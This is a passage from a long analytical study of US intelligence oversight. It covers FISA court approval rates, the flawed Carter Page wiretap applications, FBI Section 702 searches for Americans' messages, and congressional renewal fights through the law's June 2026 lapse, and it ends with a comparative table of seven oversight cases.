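| 2022 | 358 | 87 | 23 | 31% |
| 2023 | 363 | 78 | 14 | 25% |
| 2024 | 308 | 64 | 15 | 26% |
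| 2025 | 257 | 82 | 18 | 39% |

The Justice Department still publishes its own count, which is based on final applications. For 2025 it reports 254, of which the court changed only eight. The court refused three drafts outright that year. That equals the difference between 257 and 254, so the government probably never filed those drafts in final form.

Comparisons between the old and new figures can easily mislead because the method of counting changed. EPIC's *US Courts Release Revised Report on FISA* (2017) announced that the court had denied more applications in 2016 than in the previous 36 years, but that comparison spans the change. emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* raised the same objection to similar claims about 2017. The courts' statistics for that year list 26 applications denied in full, while the Justice Department reported that the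 court had denied no final applications, in whole or in part.

### Careful screening or deference

The approval rate for final applications doesn't show whether a court is doing its job. Suppose the government sends one court 100 drafts. It drops 20 that the court's staff find weak, and the judges approve the other 80. In a second court, the government files 80 applications and the judges sign them unread. Both courts approve every final application.

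Counting the changes to draft applications helps show whether judges scrutinize them, since judges who approved everything without scrutiny would not change anything. But the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts many kinds of change as a modification, including a shorter period of surveillance, a new reporting requirement and a different description of the target, and its totals do not separate them. It also leaves out cases in which the government adds facts to its application because the court doubted there was probable cause, so the published figures miss some of the most important scrutiny.

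Texas Public Radio (2013) took Walton's 24.4 per cent as the court's way of showing that it pushed back. It also noted his statement that the court's legal staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, which a critic could take as a sign that the court worked too closely with them. A careful court would use frequent meetings to find weak drafts, but a deferential one might use them to help the government repair those drafts.

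A better test is to compare the applications that judges approved with the files behind them. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, did this first for the Carter Page applications and then for 29 others.

### The Carter Page applications

In July 2016 the FBI opened an investigation, code-named Crossfire Hurricane, into possible links between the Trump campaign and Russia. That October it obtained an order to wiretap Page. An order against an American lasts at most 90 days, so the FBI sought three renewals in 2017. Four different judges approved the applications, each finding probable cause to believe that Page was an agent of a foreign power.

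DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), which Horowitz published in December 2019, identified 17 significant errors or omissions. The first application contained seven of them, and the last contained all 17 (DOJ OIG, 2023). They occurred mainly because the FBI team had not shared all the relevant information with the Justice Department lawyers who prepared the applications.

The FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page left out his relationship with another government agency, which had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. Page had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, and the FBI cited some of the same dealings as grounds for suspicion. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email so that it described Page as "not a source". Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement.

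In a second error, the FBI overstated the importance of earlier reporting by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports on Trump and Russia were central to the applications. It described that earlier reporting as "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", wording that the agent who handled Steele had not approved.

The third arose after the surveillance had begun. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account raised serious doubts about some of Steele's allegations. The last two renewal applications repeated the allegations and described the source as truthful and cooperative, without mentioning the contradictions between his account and Steele's.

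The judges could not have found any of this by reading the applications more carefully. Page knew that he had talked to the other agency, but nobody spoke for him before the court. FISA also requires a certificate from a senior FBI official and the approval of the attorney general or a senior deputy, but these officials too depended on what the investigators told them, so their reviews added little protection against an omission.

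Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents intended to mislead the court, but he also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. Clinesmith is the exception. For the most part, the Page case resembles the NSA's false reports about its alert list.

### The court's response

On 17 December 2019 Rosemary Collyer, then the presiding judge, issued a rare public order. She wrote that the FBI's conduct called into question whether its other applications were reliable, and gave it until 10 January to explain how it would make them reliable. Her successor, James Boasberg, appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official, to assess the FBI's proposals. Kris concluded that they did not go far enough. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two Page orders had lacked probable cause. According to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog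 finds 'significant lapse'*, FBI director Christopher Wray agreed that there had been illegal surveillance.

This was a vigorous response, but it came more than two years after the last renewal and depended entirely on Horowitz's work. The court had also received a similar warning long before. In November 2000 it raised concerns about errors in 75 counterterrorism applications, and in 2001 the FBI introduced the Woods Procedures. These require an agent to keep a "Woods File" for each application, with a document supporting every factual claim, and a supervisor to review it. Agents must also search the FBI's records for any past relationship between the target and the FBI, but Page's relationship was with a different agency.

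### Twenty-nine more applications

Horowitz then asked whether the Page case was typical. From a pool of more than 700 applications, his office selected 29 that were aimed at Americans and that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. By March 2020 it had found problems in all of them. The FBI could not find the Woods Files for four, and the other 25 had on average about 20 errors or inadequately supported facts each, according to the Reiss Center's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020).

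The Justice Department reviewed the same applications and, as Gordon (2020) reported that August, told the court that most of the errors were minor and that none invalidated an order. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives a later count of 209 errors that the department had reported to the court, four of which it judged material. In another 209 instances, the Woods File lacked supporting documents, although the FBI later found support elsewhere. Of more than 7,000 applications between January 2015 and March 2020, at least 183 had Woods Files that were missing, destroyed or incomplete.

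Only about 2 per cent of the reported errors were material, so most of the FBI's mistakes would probably not have changed a judge's decision. It would be wrong to assume that every application was as bad as Page's. But four material errors in a sample of 29 applications is still troubling, because each application can expose an American's private messages. The department itself judged which errors in its applications were material, and Horowitz's office took no position on how serious the errors were. Emptywheel's *The Two New Material Errors Are the News from the IG Report* identified two of the four as new, so the count could change.

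The audit is probably weaker evidence about omissions. A Woods File supports the statements an agent included in an application, so checking it is a poor way to find facts the agent left out. Several of the worst errors in the Page applications were omissions. To find such errors, auditors would have to search the whole case file for evidence in the target's favour.

Horowitz also found little sign that supervisors had reviewed the files thoroughly, and some field staff played down the importance of the rules. The FBI and the department accepted all ten of his recommendations. They had already changed their procedures, and he closed five of the recommendations immediately.

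### Outside advocates

Before the Page case, Congress had tried to give the court someone to argue against the government. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the court to designate at least five people to serve as amici curiae, or "friends of the court". A judge must appoint one when an application presents a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds in writing that this is not appropriate, and may appoint one in any other case. The Intercept's *Secret Surveillance Court Picks First Outsider* (2015) reported that the first was Preston Burton, a criminal defence lawyer known for representing accused spies.

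Judges seldom appoint these advocates. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded seven appointments of five people by the surveillance court and its court of review in 2024, a year with 352 applications. Two advocates in one case count as two appointments, so fewer than seven cases may have had an advocate. No judge that year declined to make an appointment that the law would otherwise have required.

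In April 2024 Congress extended the requirement to appoint an outside adviser to the court's reviews of the government's Section 702 certifications and procedures, whether or not they raise a new question of law. A judge can still decline to appoint one if doing so would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The same law allowed certain members of Congress to attend the court's proceedings.

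A January 2025 ruling is the best candidate for a case in which an advocate changed the outcome. The FBI had applied for electronic surveillance, and the court appointed an advocate because the application raised new or significant legal issues. The court then refused the application because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor. But the release that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published that July leaves out what the advocate argued, and the judge might have refused anyway. The advocates did not prevent the court from approving the government's Section 702 certifications two months after the ruling.

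The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people, including two lawyers added in February 2026. Fox News reported that Republican legislators objected to one of them, Jennifer Daskal, over her past ties to a Biden administration board on disinformation. Four of the ten are technical specialists. A specialist of this kind might have helped Judge Walton in 2009, when nobody at the court could examine the NSA's systems.

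An advocate would have been less useful in the Page case. The applications raised mainly factual questions, so the 2015 law did not clearly require the court to appoint one. An appointed advocate would have read the same incomplete account as the judge unless the FBI opened its files. A good lawyer might still have asked whether Page had ever worked with another agency, but could not have known that the answer in the altered email was false.

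### A court that depends on the applicant

| Question | Page applications, 2016–2017 | The 29 sampled applications, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did officials tell? | Four judges, one for each application | The judge on duty |
| When? | Before each period of surveillance | Before the surveillance, with corrections in 2020 or later |
| How accurately? | With seven significant errors or omissions at first, and 17 by the end | With 209 errors, four of them material by the department's count |
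| What could they do? | Ask questions, demand more information, refuse | The same |
| What did they do? | Approved all four, then demanded reforms after Horowitz's report | Approved all 29, then ordered a review of whether the errors mattered |

The Page wiretaps were a case of evasion, because the FBI kept important facts from the judges, in one instance by forgery. Whether deliberately or not, investigators had first failed to give those facts to the Justice Department's lawyers. The four judges did not acquiesce, because they didn't know enough to object.

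The court as an institution has less of an excuse. It knew by 2000 that FBI applications were unreliable, and by 2009 that the NSA's sworn statements were unreliable too. The 1978 law lets a judge demand any further information needed for a ruling, so judges could have requested a few complete case files each year and checked them. There is no public sign that they did so before Horowitz's report. They relied on the FBI and the Justice Department to check the facts, and both did it badly.

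The figures offer little support for the claim that the court has been captured, because a court that shared the government's outlook would be unlikely to modify or refuse between a quarter and two-fifths of its proposals. But the published statistics mainly measure how demanding judges are about the terms of an order, and demanding judges can still be too trusting about the facts.

Page's case also received unusual attention because he had advised a candidate who became president. Most targets never learn they were under surveillance, and no powerful politician asks for an inquiry on their behalf. The 29 sampled applications were reviewed only because of Page's case.

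## Section 702 and searches for Americans' messages, 2008–2026

The FBI does not need a judge's approval to search for an American's messages among those the government has already collected under Section 702, the 2008 law on surveillance of foreigners abroad. By contrast, it had to name Carter Page to a judge before wiretapping him. The surveillance court has repeatedly found that agencies broke the rules for Section 702 material, but it has always let the collection continue, sometimes after requiring changes. Congress renewed the law three times after such findings, then let it lapse in June 2026, largely because of a dispute over who should run the intelligence community.

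### Approving rules, not targets

Once a year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification, with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the judge decides whether these rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The judge can order corrections or approve the certification for up to a year. Once the certification is approved, the government may direct telephone, email and cloud companies to help it collect its targets' communications.

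Analysts choose the targets by telephone number or email address. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the online community anoni.net. The court received 257 proposed applications for ordinary wiretaps and physical searches that year, so it would have had to change greatly to rule on each Section 702 target.

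Every target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad. But when a target writes to an American, the government also gets the American's side of the exchange. Officials call this "incidental collection". Critics have long complained to Congress that there is little data on how much of this material the agencies hold.

Suppose an FBI agent is interested in a dentist in Ohio who has a cousin in Beirut. The agent would need a judge's order to get the dentist's emails from her provider. But if the cousin is a Section 702 target, the FBI may already have her messages to him, and the agent can find them by searching for her name or address. The agent must have reason to expect that this search, called a "query", will turn up foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

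Administrations of both parties have argued that the agent needs no warrant because the government collected the messages lawfully when it targeted the cousin. Critics answer that no judge considered whether the government had grounds to read the dentist's messages. The commentator Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, adds that a warrant application leaves a sworn document that someone can check afterwards, as Michael Horowitz checked the Page applications, while a query leaves only a log entry.

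### Judge Bates and the third misstatement

In 2011 the NSA collected about nine per cent of its Section 702 material "upstream", from the networks that carry internet traffic, and the rest from companies such as email providers. That April the government asked the court for another year's approval, and then disclosed to John Bates, the presiding judge, that the upstream equipment sometimes picked up several messages in one bundle. If one of them involved a target, the NSA could get the others too, including messages that Americans had sent to each other inside the country.

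From May to September Bates questioned the government in writing, through his staff and at a hearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Justice Department told him that 18,446 of the 140.9 million communications the NSA collected in six months were purely domestic, and that the agency had purged them. That is about one in 7,600, but at that rate the NSA would collect about 37,000 purely domestic communications a year.

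On 3 October Bates held in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2011) that the rules for handling upstream material violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In a footnote quoted by Lawfare, he wrote that he was "troubled" that, for the third time in less than three years, the government had disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection programme. The earlier two presumably concerned the bulk collection of telephone and internet records. In Lawfare's account, Bates was surprised to learn what his court had been approving without understanding it.

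Even so, Bates approved most of the government's request in October. The government rewrote the defective rules, and he approved the new version on 30 November. His refusal to approve the original rules led to better protection for Americans. But like Reggie Walton in 2009, he learned of the problem only because the government reported it, three years after the court had first approved the programme.

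The law was due to expire at the end of 2012. The government had to give the intelligence and judiciary committees the court's significant opinions, so their members could learn what Bates had found. In July 2012 Senator Ron Wyden got permission to say publicly that the court had, at least once, found some collection under Section 702 unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. Congress extended the law for five years that December without changing it. The public could not read the opinion until August 2013, after the Snowden leaks.

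### The FBI's searches

The rules that settled the 2011 dispute barred NSA analysts from searching upstream material for Americans. In October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had been doing so anyway. In April 2017 Rosemary Collyer, by then the presiding judge, criticized an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA over how long it had taken to report the problem. The agency stopped collecting messages that mentioned a target but were neither to nor from one, which had been one of its most intrusive practices.

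Congress next renewed the law in January 2018, for six years. It required the attorney general to adopt search rules for the court to review and required agencies to record each search for an American's messages. In a few criminal investigations, the FBI would also need a court order to read the results. These were the first real limits on the searches, but almost all searches still did not need a judge's approval.

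That October James Boasberg, a judge on the court, rejected the FBI's new rules after hearing from outside advocates. The new law clearly required the bureau's records to separate searches for Americans from other searches, so he had a definite rule to enforce when they did not. He also found that the FBI had searched on a large scale without proper grounds. In March 2017, for example, it had searched for more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its own buildings and systems, against the advice of its lawyers. The government lost its appeal on the records question in July 2019, and the FBI changed its system.

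In April 2022 Rudolph Contreras, another of the court's judges, ruled on the government's next request. He wrote that the FBI's compliance problems had "proven to be persistent and widespread". EPIC (2023) reported that FBI staff had searched for racial justice protesters, activist groups and donors to a political campaign. One analyst ran more than 23,000 searches to see whether foreign powers were influencing people connected with the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The analyst had no sign of foreign influence, according to the passage of the ruling quoted by NTD, a conservative news outlet.

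Contreras approved the programme for another year. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022) found that the FBI's rules met the law "as written and as likely to be implemented". Contreras relied on changes the FBI had made since 2021, and warned that if the violations continued he might sharply limit how many of its staff could see the data. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that he imposed no restrictions beyond those the FBI had proposed.

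### What the 278,000 counts

The ruling, which the government published in May 2023, became famous for its figure of more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* quotes the court's reference to "non-compliant" searches of "raw FISA-acquired information". The figure therefore counts searches, not people, and does not show how many searches produced anything for an analyst to read. The phrase also covers more than Section 702 data, since the FBI holds raw material from ordinary surveillance orders too. Most reports nevertheless treated the whole number as abuse of Section 702.

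A single decision to run a batch of searches can add thousands to such a count. The searches about 6 January and another batch covering more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign together numbered about 42,000. If the total includes them, they make up 15 per cent of it.

Fox News dates the searches to the year ending in November 2021, but Common Dreams, a progressive news site, dates them to 2020 and early 2021. Either way, most of the searches came before the reforms that persuaded Contreras to approve the programme. The number is therefore good evidence of what the FBI did with few checks, but not of what it has done since.

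### A tied vote on warrants

Section 702 was next due to expire at the end of 2023, and Congress extended it to April 2024 through the annual defence bill. By then Congress had the 2022 ruling and advice from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board accepted that the programme was valuable, but in September 2023 three of its five members recommended that searches for Americans' messages require the surveillance court's approval.

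On 12 April 2024 the House voted on an amendment by Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, to require a warrant for searches for Americans' messages, with exceptions for emergencies and consent. It failed on a 212–212 tie. The Biden administration and both parties' leaders on the House intelligence committee opposed it. Opponents argued that the FBI often searches for Americans who are victims of foreign hackers or spies, and that it could never show probable cause for these searches because it has no reason to suspect the victims of anything.

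Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, cast one of the 212 votes against it. As a member of the Judiciary Committee he had criticised the FBI's searches, but he said a confidential briefing he received as Speaker had given him a different perspective. The briefing came from agencies that wanted the law renewed, and the public can't judge whether it showed him something important that his colleagues had missed.

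The renewal passed the Senate by 60 votes to 34, just after the law's midnight deadline, and lasted two years. It wrote into law the FBI's rules that agents need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval to search for an American's messages, and the deputy director's approval if that person is a politician or journalist. Congress also permanently banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. But it let the government compel more kinds of companies to help. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, told Congress in January 2026 that this change "vastly" expanded the law's potential reach.

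The 2024 vote differed from the 2010 and 2011 votes on bulk telephone records because every member could read about the searches in a newspaper and the House debated the main remedy openly. If Congress acquiesced, it did so publicly and attached conditions.

In a case outside the surveillance court, a federal judge in Brooklyn held in February 2025 that the FBI should have had a warrant to search for the messages of Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident, but let the evidence stand. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* reports that no court had previously required a warrant for such searches and that the case was on its second appeal.

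### The case for the law

The intelligence agencies have claimed great value for other programmes that turned out to contribute little, including the bulk collection of telephone records. The evidence that Section 702 is valuable is better. The government has said that more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief, the president's morning intelligence summary, relies on it. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and it measures how often analysts use the material rather than what they would lose without it. But some of the law's critics accept its value. Wyden told colleagues in April 2026 that Congress could make reforms "without compromising the national security value of Section 702" (Wyden 2026).

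About 40 former officials wrote to Congress that month to urge renewal. They were unwilling to lose the law "even for a day", according to Nextgov's *Former national security officials urge Congress to renew Section 702 before expiration* (2026). There was a precedent in February 2008, when an earlier surveillance law expired and companies "delayed or refused compliance" with new requests, according to a letter that the attorney general and the intelligence director sent Congress at the time. The Department of Justice has since cited that letter.

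The FBI's record has also improved. Its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6 per cent of these searches in the 12 months ending in April 2025 followed the rules, and a government fact sheet in March 2026 gave a rate of 98.9 per cent. If these rates are right, the FBI now makes around a hundred improper searches a year. Defenders can fairly argue that the court's pressure and the 2024 act worked, and that a warrant requirement would add delay to fix a problem the FBI has mostly solved.

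The latest figures are less reassuring. Searches rose by a third in 2025, to 7,413, an increase that the government's report described as slight. A senator who opposed a simple renewal said in a speech in the Congressional Record that sensitive searches, which concern politicians, journalists and similar groups, had more than tripled that year. A compliance rate also covers only the searches that the FBI records as searches. Goitein testified in January 2026 that the FBI did not track all of its searches, so the true number might be much higher.

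### The search filters

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court ruled on the government's yearly request. The ruling is still secret, so the public knows about it only from senators and the press. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling* collects the main reports. According to Wired, the judge objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approval, written reasons and records that the law has required since 2024.

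The filters would work roughly like this. An agent opens everything the FBI holds from the Beirut cousin, a lawful target, which requires no special approval. He then filters the list to messages with the Ohio dentist. He sees the same messages he would have found by searching for her name, but the system does not count this as a search for an American. According to the *New York Times*, the judge held that narrowing the results to one American amounts to searching for that person, and ordered the government to rebuild the filters.

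The judge nonetheless approved another year of collection, perhaps with good reason, since a defective filter does not make it unlawful to collect a foreigner's messages. Nobody outside the government knows how often analysts used the filters this way, or whether anyone designed them to avoid the rules. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing.

Eight days after the ruling, the government published the fact sheet with the 98.9 per cent figure. Wired found that none of the seven fact sheets the government issued that month mentioned what the court had found. Like William Casey's sentence about the mines, the figure may be accurate, but it leaves out what readers would most have wanted to know. Unlike Casey, however, the government soon gave Congress the missing information. The Justice Department delivered the classified ruling in April, according to a letter from Senators Tom Cotton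 and Mark Warner, the Senate committee's chairman and vice chairman. The letter is reproduced in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), published by Senator Ron Wyden's office.

### The lapse of June 2026

The law was due to expire in April, but Congress passed a series of short extensions. On 30 April, when Congress passed the last one, Wyden got Cotton and Warner to ask the administration to publish the ruling within 15 days. Cotton had little patience with Wyden's campaign and warned him of "consequences", according to The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers* (2026). The administration ignored the request, even though it came from both leaders of the committee. On 3 June Wyden described the court's findings in a classified letter that senators and their cleared staff could read in a secure room.

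The House had passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191 on 29 April. The bill shifted approval of searches for Americans from FBI supervisors to FBI lawyers and added criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules, but did not require a warrant. It also included an unrelated ban on the Federal Reserve issuing a digital currency. According to Banner and Backbone's newsletter article *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill on 5 June.

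Tulsi Gabbard resigned as Director of National Intelligence in May, and President Donald Trump put Bill Pulte, a housing regulator loyal to him, in temporary charge. House Democrats refused to back any extension while Pulte held the post. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Nineteen Republicans also voted no, which Locke Step attributes to the lack of a warrant requirement. The law lapsed the next day. On 14 June Trump announced that he too opposed renewal unless Congress attached his elections bill.

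Collection continued after the lapse because Congress had provided that any authorisation in force when the law expired would remain valid until its own end date. The March approval lasts until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court keeps its authority over existing orders and that companies that comply keep their legal protection. After March 2027 the government will generally need an individual order for each target, which would end the programme in its present form because it has hundreds of thousands of targets.

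On 6 June Cotton and Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had written to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, urging him to have the agencies find other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. A president can lawfully order much surveillance outside the United States without the court's approval. But the heads of two committees that oversee surveillance were asking the executive branch to prepare to go on without the statute, whereas in 2001 Bush had come up with the idea of bypassing the law without Congress's help.

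### The lame-duck campaign

A federal law gave the administration 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify the March ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told senators in July that he expected to release the ruling before the deadline, but he did not do so. On 26 October Wyden and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, accused the administration of hoping to renew the law "while keeping Congress and the public in the dark". They demanded an explanation by 6 November, three days after the midterm elections.

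The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from 3 January 2027, and some of the law's Democratic supporters then wanted to renew it before the new Congress sat. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and its likely next chairman, argued that Congress should act in the "lame duck" session after the election because the 2027 version would be "a very different 702" (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Warner also wanted a renewal in 2026, and thought it could pass only as part of a larger bill.

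Himes may sincerely fear that a long fight next year will leave the country without the programme in March. But he was asking for a decision from a Congress that he expected to impose fewer limits, while the public still could not read the court's latest findings. Wyden, who wanted a warrant rule, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

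The attorney general, the CIA director and Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, asked Congress to act by 9 December, warning that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. But Clayton testified in mid-November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. His stronger argument was that companies might stop cooperating, as they had in 2008.

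The annual defence bill was the obvious bill to attach the renewal to. On 12 November civil liberties groups wrote to congressional leaders opposing this because members would then have no separate vote on warrants, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026). The senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee also opposed it. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that in early December negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and party leaders were considering merging it with a bill to fund the government. On 4 December the anoni.net article reported no decision on Section 702, and the government had still not published the ruling.

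### Fewer people to check

While Congress argued, the executive branch weakened two of the bodies that had examined these searches. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, who had recommended court approval of searches. That left one member, and the board needs three to act. Two of the removed members sued. Walton, who had restricted the NSA's searches in 2009, heard the case as a district judge and ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful. An appeals court suspended his ruling that summer while it considered the case.

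The board's staff could still work, and in 2026 they issued a report that largely backed the use of Section 702 since 2024, according to *IC Oversight & Authorities* (2026), an anonymous news digest. The report may well be sound, but there was no full board to question or dispute it. Much of the value of the board's earlier reports came from members arguing with each other in print.

The second body was the FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found the office short of staff and being absorbed into another division. He could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past". Five months later the government's fact sheet cited reviews by this office and the Justice Department as proof that the searches were under control.

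Neither change hid anything from Congress. But the committees and the court don't inspect the databases themselves, so they depend on others to find violations. Justice Department reviewers assessed many of the improper searches in the 2022 ruling, and government lawyers disclosed the upstream problem to Bates. With fewer people checking, the official figures can improve even if improper searches are just as common.

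### Knowing and renewing

| Question | Court, 2011 | Court, 2018–2026 | Congress, 2024 | Congress, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did officials tell? | Judge Bates | The judge handling each yearly request | Everyone, by publishing the 2022 ruling | Congress, in classified form |
| When? | Nearly three years after the first approvals | Usually after the searches had taken place | Eleven months before the vote | Within weeks of the ruling |
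| How accurately? | Earlier accounts had misstated the scope | In enough detail to expose repeated violations | In detail, with some passages blacked out | In full to Congress, while public fact sheets left the ruling out |
| What could they do? | Refuse approval, demand new rules | The same, or limit the FBI's access | Require warrants, let the law expire | The same, or insist on publication first |
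| What did they do? | Refused part, then approved new rules in eight weeks | Rejected the rules in 2018, approved them with a warning in 2022, ordered new filters in 2026 | Tied on warrants, tightened the rules, renewed for two years | Let the law lapse, then debated a renewal |

Before 2011, the NSA evaded the court, intentionally or not. After that, the problem was more a matter of acquiescence. In 2022 Contreras knew about the FBI's violations in detail and could have cut off its access, but he chose to trust its reforms. The fall in searches since then suggests that he was at least partly right. The filters suggest that he or a later judge should also have had someone check what the FBI's software counted as a search.

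This history comes closer to capture than the earlier cases do. Five judges in 15 years found serious faults, under presidents of both parties and often with good information, and the collection continued each time. But the judges' legal task is to decide whether the government's rules are adequate, so a government that rewrites its rules will usually get approval. The judges also won changes that the FBI had resisted. A captured Congress would be unlikely to have split 212 to 212 or let the law expire.

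The intelligence committees' leaders are harder to judge. They opposed the warrant in 2024. In 2026 Warner asked for the ruling's release by 15 May, and in November he backed a renewal that year although the administration had ignored his request. When the executive branch badly wants a law renewed, the renewal is one of the best means a committee leader has of forcing it to release a document.

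## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

Overseers do not always go along with the intelligence agencies. Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, although the agencies badly wanted to keep it. The agencies do not always hide what they do, either. The table below gives the answers to the five questions for all seven cases, along with who gave the order and what ended or corrected the programme. Most cases contain more than one episode, so some cells hold two answers.

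| Case | Whom did officials tell? | When? | How accurately? | What could they do? | What did they do? | Who gave the order? | What ended or corrected it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress and the CIA, 1947–1975 | A few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees | From three months before (Bay of Pigs) to four years after (Chile) | In outline, often with no record | Cut funds, question the director | Raised the budget and asked little | Mostly presidents, though the CIA often took the initiative | Press reports in 1974, then the Church and Pike inquiries |
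| Nicaragua's harbours, 1984 | Both intelligence committees | The House within weeks, the Senate about two months late | The House probably in some detail, the Senate in one sentence | Object, oppose funds | The Senate backed the money, then condemned the mining | The president approved it and the CIA carried it out | A senator's question, committee staff and the press; Congress then cut off funds |
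| Warrantless surveillance, 2001–2008 | Committee leaders, and one judge at a time | Leaders after three weeks, the judge after almost four months | In outline, with no means of checking | Leaders: protest, demand wider notice. Judges: restrict use of the results | Two leaders wrote letters; the judges kept the results out of warrants | The president | Justice Department lawyers in 2004, the press in 2005, then a judge and a new law |
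| Bulk records, 2004–2015 | The court, four committees, later most members | The court before its first orders; Congress before the votes of 2010 and 2011 | Truthfully about the scale, but falsely to the court about searches | Refuse renewal, amend the law | The court restricted searches for six months; Congress extended the law twice | The president in 2001, then the court at the government's request | The NSA ended the internet programme; a leak, an appeals court and Congress ended the telephone one |
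| CIA interrogation, 2002–2014 | Two leaders of each committee, and all members four years later | At least a month after the techniques began | Disputed at first, inaccurately in 2006 and 2007 | Protest, demand wider notice, investigate | One chairman dropped a review that a later committee carried out | The president authorised detention; the CIA destroyed the tapes on its own | The CIA's inspector general, the press and a new president |
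| Carter Page wiretaps, 2016–2017 | Four judges | Before each order | With seven significant errors or omissions at first and 17 by the end | Ask questions, refuse | Approved all four | The FBI | The Justice Department's inspector general |
| Section 702 searches, 2008–2026 | The court, then Congress | Usually after the violations | Wrongly before 2011, later in detail | Refuse, demand new rules, require warrants | The court ordered changes and let collection continue; Congress renewed the law three times | The agencies, under a law that Congress passed | Government lawyers' reports and the court's orders; the law lapsed over another dispute |

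### Late notice to Congress, wrong facts to the court

Since 1980 the law has generally required advance notice to Congress of significant intelligence activities. In the mining, surveillance and interrogation cases, officials told Congress about the disputed activity only after it had begun. The Bay of Pigs, two decades before the law, is the only disputed operation in the table that members of Congress are known to have heard about beforehand.

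Officials told committee leaders early but only in part about two programmes, the warrantless surveillance and the interrogations. These examples are not really independent, because the same White House restricted both sets of briefings and the same four legislators, Goss, Pelosi, Graham and Shelby, were the first to hear of each programme. The partial briefings may therefore be largely the policy of one administration rather than a habit of the intelligence agencies.

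The surveillance court's experience is more consistent. In the three cases that depended on its approval (bulk records, Page and Section 702), the government gave it an account that was false or left out something important. As far as the public record shows, Justice Department lawyers or an inspector general, rather than a judge, discovered the original error each time.

Presidents ordered or approved the disputed programmes in five cases, while the FBI acted largely on its own in wiretapping Page and in its Section 702 searches. This probably helps to explain why Congress and the court were evaded in different ways. A president can choose which legislators hear about a programme, and can try to bypass the court altogether, as Bush did. Once the government needs a judge's signature, it has to give the judge some account, which depends on what busy officials know and bother to check.

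Correction usually began with people outside the group that officials had briefed. Newspapers prompted the inquiries of 1975 and exposed the warrantless interceptions. The mining is a partial exception. Committee staff uncovered the CIA's role shortly before the press did, but only after Pell, who was not on the committee, asked about it. There are two other possible exceptions. Stennis privately pressed the CIA to leave Laos, though the war there was public knowledge by then. Wyden and Udall may have helped to end the bulk collection of internet records by asking for proof that it worked.

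Once other people had found the problem, Congress and the courts often acted. Congress cut off the Contras' funding and banned bulk collection under Section 215, and Judge Walton took away the NSA's power to approve its own searches. Congress and the courts therefore had enough legal power in these cases, but had lacked either the facts or the will to act on them.

### Cases that do not fit one label

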